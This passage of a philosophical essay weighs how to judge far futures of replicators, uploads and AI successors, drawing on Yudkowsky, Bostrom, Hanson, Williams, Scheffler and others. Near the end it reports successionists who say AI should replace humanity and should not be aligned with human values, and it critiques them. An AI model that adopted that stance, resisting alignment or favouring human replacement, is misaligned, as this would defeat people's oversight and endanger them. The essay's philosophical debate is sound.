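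The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, developed a similar idea as a possible goal for an extremely powerful AI. In one example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his "volition". Reflection can correct motives as well as factual mistakes. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and says he wants to protect other people. If he really hates Steve and would be horrified at himself once the hatred faded, his volition does not include the murder. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and had matured together. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, limits this to wishes that most existing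 people would predictably share.

Yudkowsky describes three things that can go wrong. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when a man called Fred might turn out to want either of two lives. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the wishes of our distant future selves can easily be grounds for preventing an action today, but rarely for requiring one. Suppose those selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

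The main problem is how far to take the reflection. Stopping early leaves present mistakes in place, but continuing long enough changes the person reflecting so much that it is unclear why their opinion should bind anybody. Bostrom's version has the same problem, because becoming perfectly acquainted with posthuman life might change a person's standards as radically as Agar feared enhancement would. Vaccari (2019), in *Why Should We Become Posthuman?*, argues that the only morally compelling reason to become posthuman would be that posthumanity is better than present humanity, and that Bostrom's arguments fail to show that it is.

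### What the descendants want

Letting descendants judge for themselves seems like the modest choice. A reader of Sotala's essay suggested something like this by asking why the present view should decide the matter. Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* opens with an imagined cosmopolitan who would let the future go its own way, free of the prejudices of "four-limbed Squishy Things".

The trouble is that almost any future that lasts would pass this test. People who dislike how their society works will try to change it, and people who like it will leave it alone. Suppose that in each generation a society has a 10 per cent chance of turning into something else if its members dislike it, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if they like it, and that its replacement is equally likely to please or displease them. Disliked societies then last 10 generations on average and liked ones last 1,000, so in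 the long run

share of time spent in societies that their members like = 1,000 ÷ (1,000 + 10) ≈ 99%.

The calculation does not depend on what the societies are like, so they could be full of music or drudgery. Engineering could raise the share further. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies how AI may affect the long-term future, points out that people could design digital minds that never complain about servitude and even enjoy it, though the servitude might still be bad.

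A stable future fails the test only if its inhabitants hate it and cannot change it. That would be true of enslaved ems, and of copiers left permanently frustrated because they have filled all the hardware. If replicators have no attitudes, the test gives no result. It also cannot rank two futures whose inhabitants are content, since each population may prefer its own.

Judging descendants by their own values is appealing partly because people today value others getting what they want. But someone who judges by present values can also count a descendant's satisfaction in favour of her future, without letting her wants decide what counts as good. A father can be glad that his son enjoys working as a debt collector without concluding that debt collecting is admirable.

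### Winning at natural selection

Hanson asks which of the influences that made us we should accept as part of ourselves and which we should reject as random errors. One extreme is to accept them all, and so to honour even every passing mood that ever affected a choice. At the other extreme, people see themselves as products of genetic and cultural selection whose core aim is to go on winning. They treat anything about themselves that will not help their descendants to be selected in the long run as a mistake to correct. Most people are somewhere in between. They would keep their love of their children even if it stopped leading to more descendants, but would gladly lose a phobia. Hanson can find no principled place to draw that line and thinks the first extreme is hard to accept, so he leans towards the second, though he admits it may feel awkward.

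The lack of a principled line is a weak reason to choose an extreme. Everest is clearly a mountain, even though no exact height separates hills from mountains. Hanson's preferred extreme also requires choices that evolution does not settle, such as how much weight to give genes relative to culture and how much a descendant can change before it stops being ours.

A commenter on the post tested it with two futures. In one, our descendants are unintelligent, mouse-like rodents, which aliens who are fond of them have spread across the galaxy. In the other, our descendants are intelligent but far fewer, and live only on Earth. The rodents are by far the more successful lineage, yet the commenter expected Hanson to choose the intelligent descendants. Hanson had answered the earlier example of mindless frogs by saying that such a lineage would soon lose out, but in this example the aliens will protect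 the rodents for millions of years.

Hanson has a better argument in *On Evolved Values*. If generous acts reduce the long-term reproduction of whatever produces them, there will be fewer such acts later, and he asks whether civilisation is better off with more now and fewer in future. In an interview for the podcast The Trajectory, he also warned that humanity is losing the capacity to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order. Both points matter to anyone who wants generosity to last, but they are reasons to help generous people thrive and multiply for the sake of generosity, not reasons to value reproduction alone.

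### Moral facts and the meaning of "good"

Moral realism, as used here, is the view that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks, just as the Earth went round the Sun even when everyone believed the opposite. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) applies this view to the far future, arguing that if what is objectively valuable conflicts with what we want, we should choose what is objectively valuable. If nothing is objectively valuable, the conflict cannot arise, and careful reflection will produce an improved version of human values.

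It is unclear how people would discover the moral facts, or whether they would care about them. Forethought suspects that the true morality, if there is one, would seem very weird to most people. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people to act on it, they may avoid learning claims that would require large sacrifices. Otherwise, they may learn the truth without changing their behaviour, like the many people who believe they should give more to charity but do not.

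Yudkowsky rejects this kind of realism in *The Meaning of Right*. He writes that if a great light in the sky announced that pain was better than happiness, obeying it would still be our own decision. A realist could answer that such an announcement would be a good reason to distrust the light.

But Yudkowsky also denies that our descendants could make replication good just by coming to value it. If a pill made him want to kill people, he might do it, but it would still be wrong. When he calls something right, he means that it does well on a huge set of questions, such as whether the child lived and whether people are happy and in control of their lives. None of these questions is about what the person judging wants, so changing that person's brain does not change the answers. In the same way, Everest would not shrink if people in the year 3000 used the word "metre" for a longer distance.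 His set also includes any arguments that would persuade him if he heard them, so his view is a form of the reflective standard with a fixed starting point.

Philosophers have compared "good" with words like "water". Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is some other chemical. The inhabitants call this liquid "water", but their word refers to a different substance from ours, so nobody thinks the two planets disagree about water. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected that "good" is different, because if we met people who used it for a different set of things, we would think they disagreed with us about what is good.

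Geoffrey Sayre-McCord (1997), in *Good on Twin Earth*, accepts part of the comparison, since moral terms also seem to refer to something and are hard to define. But he argues that we leave it to chemists to say what water is, whereas we change our views about what is good by revising our moral theories. If he is right, replicators who call copying "good" may be mistaken about a subject they share with us, while on Yudkowsky's view they would be using a different word that sounds the same.

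On either view, redefining a word cannot make a future good. But the argument about meaning does not show that present values have special authority. A replicator philosopher could fix the meaning of a replicator word in the same way and correctly conclude that human life rates very badly by that standard.

### How the two futures fare

The table applies the standards to two stable worlds. In the replicator world, competition has left only beings that want to copy themselves, if they want anything at all. In the gradual world, people have implants and very long lives, but they still have friends and separate minds, and something restrains copying.

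| Standard | Main difficulty | Replicator world | Gradual world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present values | People may be mistaken or undecided | Bad or worthless to nearly everyone | Good to many, though some people object to implants |
| Reflective values | It is unclear how far to take reflection, or whether people would agree | Probably bad, with more doubt if the replicators are numerous and happy | Probably good, but perhaps far short of the best |
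| Descendants' values | Almost any stable future passes | Good if the replicators are content, no result if they want nothing | Good if the people are content |
| Evolutionary origins | Rodents can rank above people | Good, if the replicators carry on our lineage | Good only while it keeps up with its rivals |
| Attitude-independent facts | Nobody knows how to check them | Depends on the facts | Depends on the facts |

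Only the evolutionary standard gives a reason to prefer the replicator world just because it contains replicators. If the descendants in both worlds are content, the worlds rank equally by the descendants' own values, which may surprise people who adopted that standard to be open-minded. The entries for attitude-independent facts are more informative than they look. Realists nearly always believe already that pain is bad and friendship is good, so they will start by rating the two worlds much as other people do. Unlike others, they accept that these ratings could be wrong even if everyone agreed with them after unlimited reflection.

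### Does losing one value ruin everything?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that any future, not only one of replicators, will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it come, reliably and in detail, from human morals and the principles by which people revise them. He gives three examples of minds that keep almost all human values. One lacks only boredom, so it replays the best possible experience until the end of time. Another wants the feelings of making a discovery, falling in love and helping a friend, but does not care whether any of these things happen. The third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky is not sure such a mind is possible.

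Whether losing one value makes a future worthless depends on how values combine. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on each of consciousness, variety, love, knowledge and humour. A future that scores 1 on four of these and 0 on the fifth has 80 per cent of the maximum value if we average the scores, but none if we multiply them.

Different goods seem to combine in different ways. For anyone who thinks a world without experience is worthless, consciousness multiplies the value of everything else. Humour seems more like something that adds to the total, because a galaxy of loving, curious people who never laughed would be poorer but hardly worthless. People disagree about how boredom fits in. A strict hedonist sees nothing wrong with a billion years of the same bliss, while someone who values variety may see little value in it after the first day.

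Yudkowsky partly allows for this, since he says that only some single losses would destroy everything. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. He adds that if an alien species had independently evolved just these few, we might want to be friends with it. This is hard to reconcile with the demand that descendants inherit human values in detail, because if aliens with three of our qualities could be our friends, descendants with the same three could be much better than nothing.

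His examples also remove a value completely. If ten values multiply and each falls to 99 per cent of its former strength, about 90 per cent of the total remains. If each falls to 90 per cent, about 35 per cent remains, and if each falls to half, only about a thousandth remains. So even when values multiply, most of the total can survive small changes, but not large changes to every value at once.

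The minds in the examples also have complete control. A man who never gets bored may eat the same breakfast every day and harm nobody, but a mind that never got bored and controlled a galaxy could fill it with repetitions of a single experience. Where many minds share power, a good that some of them lack can survive among the others, unless selection removes it from them too.

Yudkowsky rejects the hope that boredom would evolve anywhere because it is useful. He argues that an efficient agent tries only enough options to find a good one and then repeats it, whereas humans want novelty for its own sake because of an accident of evolution. His argument is convincing if the agent's surroundings stay the same. Rivals that kept changing would force an agent to keep searching, but only for things that helped it compete, so it would not seek out most novels.

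He is more persuasive when he says that good things usually exist because someone who wanted them acted to create them. Even the cosmopolitan's wish for a strange and wonderful future is a human wish, and it will have no effect unless someone who holds it has influence. But natural selection is at least one exception, since it had no aim and still produced creatures that love one another and make music. Yudkowsky accepts this in *The Meaning of Right*, where he writes that love has to begin from non-love. Since it happened once, it could happen again, although nobody knows how often it does.

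### Might we misread our descendants?

In the LessWrong thread about Sotala's essay, the commenter who had asked about jewelheads wondered whether an alien would describe present humans as replicators that care only about copying themselves and may not be conscious. Another commenter answered that the alien would be mistaken, because humans are conscious and obviously care about more than reproduction, or birth rates would not fall in rich countries. The first commenter replied that the alien might attribute falling birth rates to crowding or a chemical such as car exhaust. He said that when we imagine our descendants, we are in the alien's position and cannot judge them.

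The other participant answered that Sotala's replicators were hypothetical, so people could not misread them the way they can misread something they observe. If the replicators are defined as caring only about copying, then that is all they care about, and anyone who doubts it has changed the hypothetical. The commenter still objected that we might not even know what "being conscious" could mean for such beings.

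Each of them was right about a different question. One is whether a world that fits a description would be bad, and the other is whether some real future fits it. A juror can be certain that murder is wrong without knowing whether the defendant did it. The alien's mistake is a reason to be careful before we decide that we are looking at a world of mindless copying, but it has no bearing on whether such a world would be bad.

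Care in judging whether a strange future is empty of value could matter a great deal. Suppose that one in ten of the strange futures open to us is empty of everything we value, and that observers like us would correctly recognise 90 per cent of the empty ones but wrongly call 30 per cent of the others empty. Out of 1,000 such futures, we would call 90 empty ones and 270 others empty, so only a quarter of the futures we called empty would be. These numbers are invented, but anyone who wants to prevent a future because it looks empty needs some estimate of the real ones.

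The philosopher David Roden gives a reason to expect many such errors. In *Posthuman Life* (2014), he describes posthumans as descendants of humans, or of human technology, that have broken away from human society and can live independently of it. Roden sees no good reason to assume that they would share our kind of mind or our ethics, so we cannot work out in advance what they would be like. We could find out only by making some or becoming some, and by then it might be too late to go back. This is a problem for hopeful and fearful forecasts alike, but a universe of agony would be just as bad. Selection also allows some prediction about even very strange beings, since kinds that leave no successors will not last long.

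Our ancestors would probably have disliked us too. A Puritan from 1650 who saw a modern city's empty churches and open shops on a Sunday might conclude that its people were lost. Few of us would accept his verdict, so we should be less confident in our own verdict on people in the year 5000. How much less confident depends on why he condemned us. If he was wrong about the facts, or would have changed his mind after living here for a while, the reflective standard already corrects for errors like his. If he simply had different values, it is unclear why his mistake, if it was one, should count against our view of anyone else.

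He may also have been partly right. Forethought warns that history will look like moral progress to whoever lives at the end of it, because people take their values from their own time. It mentions two possible examples of moral decline: smaller families, which someone who wants the greatest total happiness might regret, and factory farming, which did not exist in 1900 and now kills more than 70 billion land animals a year. Even so, the Puritan would have recognised much of our city, such as parents playing with their children, and he would have been astonished at how few of the children died. A visitor from our time would find nothing of that kind in the replicator world.

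### Does evolution discredit our values?

Evolution helped to shape our dislike of a replicator world, and some philosophers think that values with such an origin deserve no trust. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain the reasoning with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that natural selection had a similar effect on our values. It largely shaped them, and we have no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors to reproduce, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched those truths.

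If Street is right, nobody can confidently say that a replicator world is good or bad as a matter of attitude-independent fact. Her argument doesn't support Hanson's preferred extreme, because the judgement that winning at natural selection is what matters comes from the same evolved brains as our other values. In its most sweeping form, the argument leaves nothing to replace the values it rejects. Dale and Saad note that even deciding to follow the true moral theory, whatever that is, would rest on a value judgement that the argument also covers.

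Street concludes that moral facts depend on our attitudes. Nobody thinks that evolution discredits table manners, because creatures with a different history would have different manners and be right to follow them. Dale and Saad doubt that this fully avoids the debunking problem. Suppose that what is right is whatever people would settle on after full reflection, and that someone who thinks it always wrong to waste food would give up that belief on learning how it evolved. Evidence about how the belief evolved is then evidence that it is false. Debunking can therefore still threaten the reflective standard, though not someone who judges by present values and doesn't care where they came from.

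Narrower debunking arguments are more plausible. Dale and Saad list several, aimed at selfishness, revenge and favouring our own species. If these arguments succeed, they weaken any objection to replicators that depends only on replicators being strange or not human. They do little to weaken the objection that replicators might suffer. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that impartial concern for everyone's good survives debunking even though self-interest does not.

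In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky replies to the sweeping version of this doubt, which distrusts all our moral beliefs at once. He points out that any judgement that human brains are untrustworthy is itself made by human brains. We can examine a suspected prejudice using our other moral beliefs, but if we suspend them all, we have nothing left to examine it with. Someone who claims to know nothing about morality cannot reject even the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says". This is good advice about how to proceed, and people did eventually reject slavery by arguing from other things they believed. But it does not answer Street, who could say that a set of evolved beliefs may become perfectly consistent without getting any closer to the truth.

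### Would careful thinkers agree?

The reflective standard gives one answer only if people who reflected carefully would reach the same conclusions. Forethought thinks most would not. People now agree that health and wealth are good, partly because both help with almost any aim. Once technology lets everyone pursue their ultimate aims directly, a hedonist's perfect life might be uniform bliss with few desires, which a desire theorist could consider worse than an ordinary life. People also hide unpopular views or give them up under pressure. The Mormon church prohibited polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a revelation after years of pressure from the US government.

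Present agreement may also reflect how little thinking people have done, and more thinking could lead them further apart. Similarly, two people who start from the same spot and each walk 10 metres can end up at most 20 metres apart, but if they each walk 100 miles, they could end up 200 miles apart.

If there are no moral facts, it is hard to see why people who reflect on their values would reach the same conclusions. Even two people who concluded that we should create as much happiness as possible would still need to agree on what happiness is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently and which of countless possible experiences are best. Forethought calls these choices "free parameters" and finds more of them in the process of reflection, such as how far people are willing to move from their starting views. It also doubts that people would act on the conclusions they reached.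 If you were buying your partner a birthday present and learned that, after centuries of reflection, you would spend the money on strangers, you might well buy the present anyway.

*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* argues that some disagreements get settled because people who pay attention abandon policies that fail. Its example is the Chinese government advising Cuba to adopt market reforms. Learning from failure in this way should bring people closer together on how to achieve their aims. But a policy fails only relative to an aim, so two governments with different aims could both succeed.

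Forethought does not conclude that the future will be worthless. William MacAskill, one of its authors, previously put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent, partly because people who disagree can trade. If one group wants a pleasant version of ordinary life and another wants as much happiness as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second all the other galaxies within reach, and each might get nearly everything it wanted.

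Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar proposal in case there are no moral facts. If half of humanity would accept one moral theory on reflection, 30 per cent another and 20 per cent a third, AIs should act as if a parliament with those proportions were in charge. He guesses that the resulting world would have less than 10 per cent of the value of one built on the correct morality, if there is one. He also guesses that a world nobody deliberately steered would have less than 10 per cent of the value of the compromise, and so less than 1 per cent of the value of the best world. He illustrates the stakes with totalists, who add up everyone's well-being, and critical-level theorists, who think an extra life improves the world only if it is better than some minimum. A totalist's ideal world might be full of lives below that minimum, and critical-level theorists would then think it worse than a world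 with no lives at all.

All these figures are guesses about how much people would disagree about which future is best. Ruling out a future requires less agreement than choosing the best one, and Yudkowsky designed his proposal on that principle. Hardly anyone who starts from happiness, friendship or knowledge defends a future of mindless replicators, so these people could reject it together without agreeing on anything else. But a totalist and someone who cares above all about friendship could both reflect for a million years, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether a future with enormous numbers of happy replicators would be better than the gradual one.

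## Does it matter whether our successors are human?

Some people reject a future of happy replicators because the replicators' lives contain so little besides copying. But suppose that our successors love one another, write music and study dinosaurs, and that their lives go at least as well as ours on every theory of well-being. Suppose also that nobody killed or coerced anyone to make room for them, and that the last humans died of old age after choosing to have no children. By any impartial measure, a good life counts equally whoever lives it, so this future is as good as one full of equally happy humans, but many people would still feel that something was missing from it.

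Three ties could connect these successors to us, and one often holds without the others. The first is causal descent, an unbroken chain of births or copies that leads back to human beings. The second is likeness in how they think, feel and live. The third is the attachment of people alive now, who may care about these successors or about something they carry on.

| Successor | Descent from humans | Likeness to us | Attachment today |
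|---|---|---|---|
| Great-grandchildren | Yes | Close | Strong |
| An upload of a friend | Yes, by copying | Close at first | Strong |
| A pure replicator whose first ancestor was an upload | Yes | None | None |
| A machine that learned from human writing | No, though humans built it | Partial | Varies |
| Aliens who happen to love and make music | No | Partial | None until we meet them |

Descent alone looks like a weak reason to care about our successors. A pure replicator could have human ancestors, but hardly anyone would find that comforting, and adoptive parents love children who do not descend from them. The average share of genes inherited from a given ancestor also halves with each generation, falling to about 0.1 per cent after ten. Someone who cares about people in the year 5000 must therefore be loyal to a group rather than a family.

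If we want successors to resemble us because we are kind and curious, those traits already count on an impartial measure, and aliens who had them would do as well. Likeness gives a separate reason to prefer humans only if we also want successors to share traits that are not especially good, such as two legs or a taste for gossip. People might well want that, but then their reason is attachment to our own ways. The argument from likeness therefore depends largely on whether attachment to humanity is a good reason for anything.

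### Is loyalty to humans a prejudice?

Bernard Williams defended attachment to humanity in a lecture called "The Human Prejudice". Critics call this attachment speciesism, a bias like racism or sexism. According to a short description on the University of Oregon's page for the lecture, Williams accuses them of "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe".

*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) explains Williams's argument that the universe has no point of view from which humans could matter or fail to matter. Humans matter more to us, just as a mother can put her son first without thinking him the most important boy in the world. Critics such as Peter Singer think that a trait like the ability to suffer or to reason should count, rather than being human. Williams asked why those traits should count and not others. The critics could answer that we value those traits, but most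 of us also value being human. If they answer instead that the traits are simply better, they are assuming that the universe has a point of view after all.

This treats the two kinds of reason as more equal than they are. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, objects that anyone who values humans for their complex cultures can value an animal's culture for the same reason, whereas "because they are human" applies only to humans. Pain is an even clearer case. A creature in pain minds it, so its pain is bad for it whatever anyone else, even a cosmic observer, thinks.

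The comparison with racism is also hard to dismiss. Williams observed that racists usually try to justify themselves with false claims, about intelligence for example, whereas people who favour humans rarely feel the need for a further reason. Julian Savulescu, a bioethicist who argues that we have duties to posthumans, replied that this difference is accidental, since a racist could also treat race as a basic reason that needs no further justification. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that he admitted the difference might not clear humanism of being a prejudice. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it does not answer Savulescu's objection, because even a very deep attitude can be one we should give up. Williams also noted that oppressed people eventually speak up for themselves, which animals never will. In this respect, posthumans could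 be more like oppressed people than like animals.

Williams imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who decide that the universe would be better without our prejudices, or without us. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes a passage in which he says the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" He compared resisting the aliens to defending a people's culture against a stronger power.

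But people can resist an invasion without being loyal to their species. Savulescu accepts that people may fight for their lives out of self-interest, even against someone who is trying to make the world better. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander discusses a similar alien fleet and appeals to ordinary rights to life, liberty and property. He asks whether a Native American would have been racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out their people. A better test of Williams's view is his gentler case, in which the aliens painlessly remove our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Most people would object to that too, but their reason could be that nobody had asked them. If everyone agreed to the change, or if humans freely stopped having children, loyalty would be almost the only objection left.

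Williams's loyalty to human beings may extend to more beings than its critics assume. Savulescu imagines discovering that half of the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. He thinks we would probably not be very bothered, and concludes that species does not matter to us. Grau replies that "human being" in ethics is an everyday idea, older than genetics, and that it would still apply to our silicon neighbours. If so, it might also apply to an upload that lived among us and had ordinary family relationships. Someone with Williams's loyalty might then have no objection to a world of such uploads.

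### Wanting what we love to last

Samuel Scheffler, who thinks our values took shape in mortal lives, offers a more general basis for attachment. In *Why Worry about Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that to value something is partly to want it to last. We would be puzzled by someone who claimed to love choral singing but did not care whether anyone sang after next year. Human extinction would end songs, friendships, jokes and family parties, so people who value these things have a reason to want humanity to continue even if they have no children. This reason is conservative in the same way as the attachment to existing things that Nebel discusses.

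The wish for what we value to last covers practices as well as people, so it can favour non-human successors. Much of what we value would last if posthumans went on singing Bach and telling our jokes, but not if they wrote better music and forgot ours. Humans forget music too, though. Few people today could sing anything from the year 1000, and hardly anyone thinks this is a tragedy, so wanting music to last cannot mean wanting every song to last forever.

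One opponent of replacement argues from love of one's own kind. This writer concedes that a definition of moral value that required human flesh would be hard to justify, but would not want relatives sterilised to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people, and feels the same way about humanity. The writer would accept very gradual improvement in which each generation comes from the last and endorses the process, as when apes evolved into us. The writer contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might be as admirable as any human, but they would not be descended from the chimpanzees.

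The writer calls this preference "hardwired", and a critic answered that people also have a hardwired urge to hurt their opponents, which they work hard to resist. This is a good reply to an appeal to biology but a weaker one to the preference itself, because most people who think carefully about their love for their families want to keep it, while fewer want to keep their vengefulness. The same critic would want to meet any successors before accepting them, to see whether they inspired the same joy as a child at play. People can grow attached to successors in this way, although meeting them cannot change anyone's ancestry.

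Partiality also has limits. A father may buy his daughter a bicycle when he could have given the money to charity, but he may not steal one from another child. Loyalty to humanity could similarly justify having children and keeping a place for them, but not enslaving successors who already exist. Other reasons can also outweigh this loyalty. Someone who gives human lives twice their impartial weight should still prefer a non-human world if, judged impartially, it is more than twice as good as the human one.

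### Human nature and dignity

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama worried about a world that humans and posthumans would share. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argued that equal rights rest on a nature all people share. He called its essential core "Factor X" and did not identify it with any single trait. He thought reason, language, emotion and moral choice form a whole, so redesigning one part may damage the rest. If some people made themselves into a superior kind, they might see no reason to treat everyone else as equals.

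Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that "dignity" can mean either a moral status that all people share or a kind of excellence that some have more of than others, such as composure in the face of death. He saw no reason why posthumans should lack either. Societies have already extended equal status to many people they once excluded, and people of very unequal talents live under the same laws.

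Bostrom argues persuasively that posthumans could have dignity. If beings earn respect through a combination of reason, language, emotion and moral choice, posthumans could earn it too. But they might still refuse to respect us, and the history of slavery gives us reason to worry about how groups with much more power treat those with less. We might also lose something by being replaced, since, as Grau says, being human can matter even if some non-humans have an equal or higher moral status.

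### Whose descendants?

Caplan and Hanson's quarrel over *The Age of Em* was partly about the word "descendants". Hanson advises readers who see no point in imagining "the lives of your descendants" to stop reading. Caplan objected on Econlib that almost everyone takes their descendants to be biological humans, and that the book contains very little about them. He thought Hanson had assumed without argument that ems are as human as anyone else, and that a neutral author would have given half the book to ems and half to biological humans.

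In the comments on a later post at Econlib (2016), Hanson replied that Caplan's horror at human extinction made sense only to people who think moral value requires a particular kind of atom. That is unfair to Caplan, who doubted that ems would be conscious and so had an obvious reason to care what minds are made of. Hanson also denied being indifferent to biological humans. Their extinction lowered his score for the future by 0.1 points, or 2 per cent of the value of everything to come, and he called that a huge harm.

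Even if ems are conscious and count as human, most of them would not be *your* descendants. Hanson's thousand clans would come from about one in eight million of the people now alive, and everybody else would have to rely on their biological families for descendants. So for nearly all of Hanson's readers, "your descendants" can only mean the descendants of their species. One of Caplan's readers described a different case, in which everyone in the world wakes up inside a computer with an unchanged mind and can have a robot body very cheaply. Every family would then continue, at least if people survive uploading. Another reader doubted that extinction would be permanent once ems existed, since anyone able to scan a brain could probably make sperm and egg cells and bring humans back.

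### Could an AI be one of us?

The word "humanity" can include our descendants. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli notes that the philosopher Toby Ord uses it to include any new kinds of moral agent we create, and that Hilary Greaves would not be concerned merely because our successors had evolved into another species. Sauchelli argues that whether an AI could be one of us depends on what we are.

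According to animalism, each of us is a living organism, so no machine could be one of us. If a ruined environment forced people to gradually replace everything except the upper parts of their brains with artificial parts, an animalist would have to say that they had gone extinct, which Sauchelli suspects many people would not accept. On the psychological approach, we are minds. An upload could then be one of us, and so could a conscious AI with the right continuity between its mental states, unless such states need a living brain. On this approach, an event that erased everybody's memories could also end humanity, even if all their bodies stayed alive.

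But a being is not one of us just because it is the same kind of thing as we are. Aliens with minds would also be psychological beings, but nobody would say that humanity had survived because they were alive. Sauchelli's conditions for AI require only that it be like us. An upload would also be descended from a human, and its friends would be attached to it, while a newly built AI may have neither connection. Sauchelli is not convinced that machines can have our kind of consciousness, and so doubts that current AI systems meet the conditions.

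The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, by contrast, defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", partly because it may matter to us that human bodies continue. Sauchelli wants a stronger reason why their continuation should matter. If Williams is right, Finneron-Burns does not need one, but she cannot expect people who feel no attachment to human bodies to agree with her.

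### What Alexander would want successors to keep

Alexander's essay begins with a quarrel at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015. Larry Page, a founder of Google, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life, and Musk answered that he was pro-human. Alexander can imagine siding with either man, depending on what the successors are like. In his optimistic story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, remember humans fondly, argue about politics and make art we could understand no better than a caveman could understand *Ulysses*. In his pessimistic story, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paper clips.

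He most wants our successors to be conscious, because the permanent disappearance of consciousness might be a total loss. He would also be more willing to accept them if they were distinct individuals. Millions of instances of a single AI model already exist, but together they might be more like a hive mind than a nation. He also wants art, science, philosophy and curiosity to continue. Even a machine devoted to making paper clips would study physics, but music may be an accidental by-product of how human brains work, and ruthless optimisation for a single goal could remove it.

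Alexander doubts that humans will keep a place in the future by merging with AI, noting that people have never merged with swords, cars or laptops. For about ten years after a computer beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, teams of grandmasters and programs could beat programs alone, but now the human adds nothing. Alexander expects any similar period in other kinds of work to end before merging becomes possible. If he is right, the strongest competitors may have no human ancestors.

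His list leaves out love and kindness, so a species of conscious, artistic individuals could meet it and still be cruel. He partly makes up for this by saying he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI that did not want to replace us by force. He does not require our successors to be descended from us or to have human bodies, and he does not expect AIs that meet his conditions to appear by default.

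Musk may have changed his mind since the party. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". (A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software.) Torres (2026) writes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took him to mean that machines should replace our species.

### The successionists

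Successionists would welcome such a replacement. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), they see AI as humanity's rightful heir. Because they think AIs could become our moral superiors, they consider it wrong to hold AI back, or even to align it with human values. Vox's reporter attended a symposium in New York in September 2025 on creating a "worthy successor", where the organiser, Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and feel kinds of bliss we cannot imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it?

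The torch image makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a flame can pass from one torch to another without loss. When one person dies and another is happy, the first person has still lost their life. If Faggella is right about how blissful machines could be, we have a reason to create them, but not to end humanity unless there is no room for both.

A researcher at a large AI company told Vox's reporter that he could accept human extinction because AIs had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would live on. This is a weak connection. Latin literature shaped most later European writing, but no Roman would have thought that this made up for the death of every Roman. Richard Sutton, a prominent AI researcher, claims a closer connection. In remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he likens AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button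 to turn a child off. They would not, because they love the child, so Sutton would have to show that we should feel the same way about AIs.

One critic of successionism imagines a stranger who offers a walker a "forestier" forest of plastic trees. Whenever the walker names something they like about real trees, the stranger promises plastic ones with more of it. The critic fears that the same could happen to happiness or love if an AI increased whatever we had defined and let everything else disappear. Some successionists say they value complexity, for example, but on one standard mathematical definition random noise is as complex as anything can be. A reader objected that plastic trees would obviously be worse, and described a forest that would be better, with giant redwoods, fireflies and no mosquitoes.

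The story is a good warning against trusting a definition. It does not apply to successors who live well by every impartial measure, since by hypothesis they have lost nothing that such a measure would detect. A walker who still preferred the old forest to the one with fireflies would have to say that they loved the old one. Vox's reporter says much the same about humanity, arguing that value is always value to someone and that we are valuable to us.

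### Replacement by our own children

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of transhumanism, thinks the attention to successionists hides a more common view, that posthumans should be transformed versions of ourselves. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interview in which the investor Peter Thiel hesitated for a long time over whether the human race should endure. Thiel eventually said yes, then added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes people who want this kind of transformation from those who would build new beings to displace us, as an invasive species displaces native ones on an island. Torres argues that our species would disappear either way.

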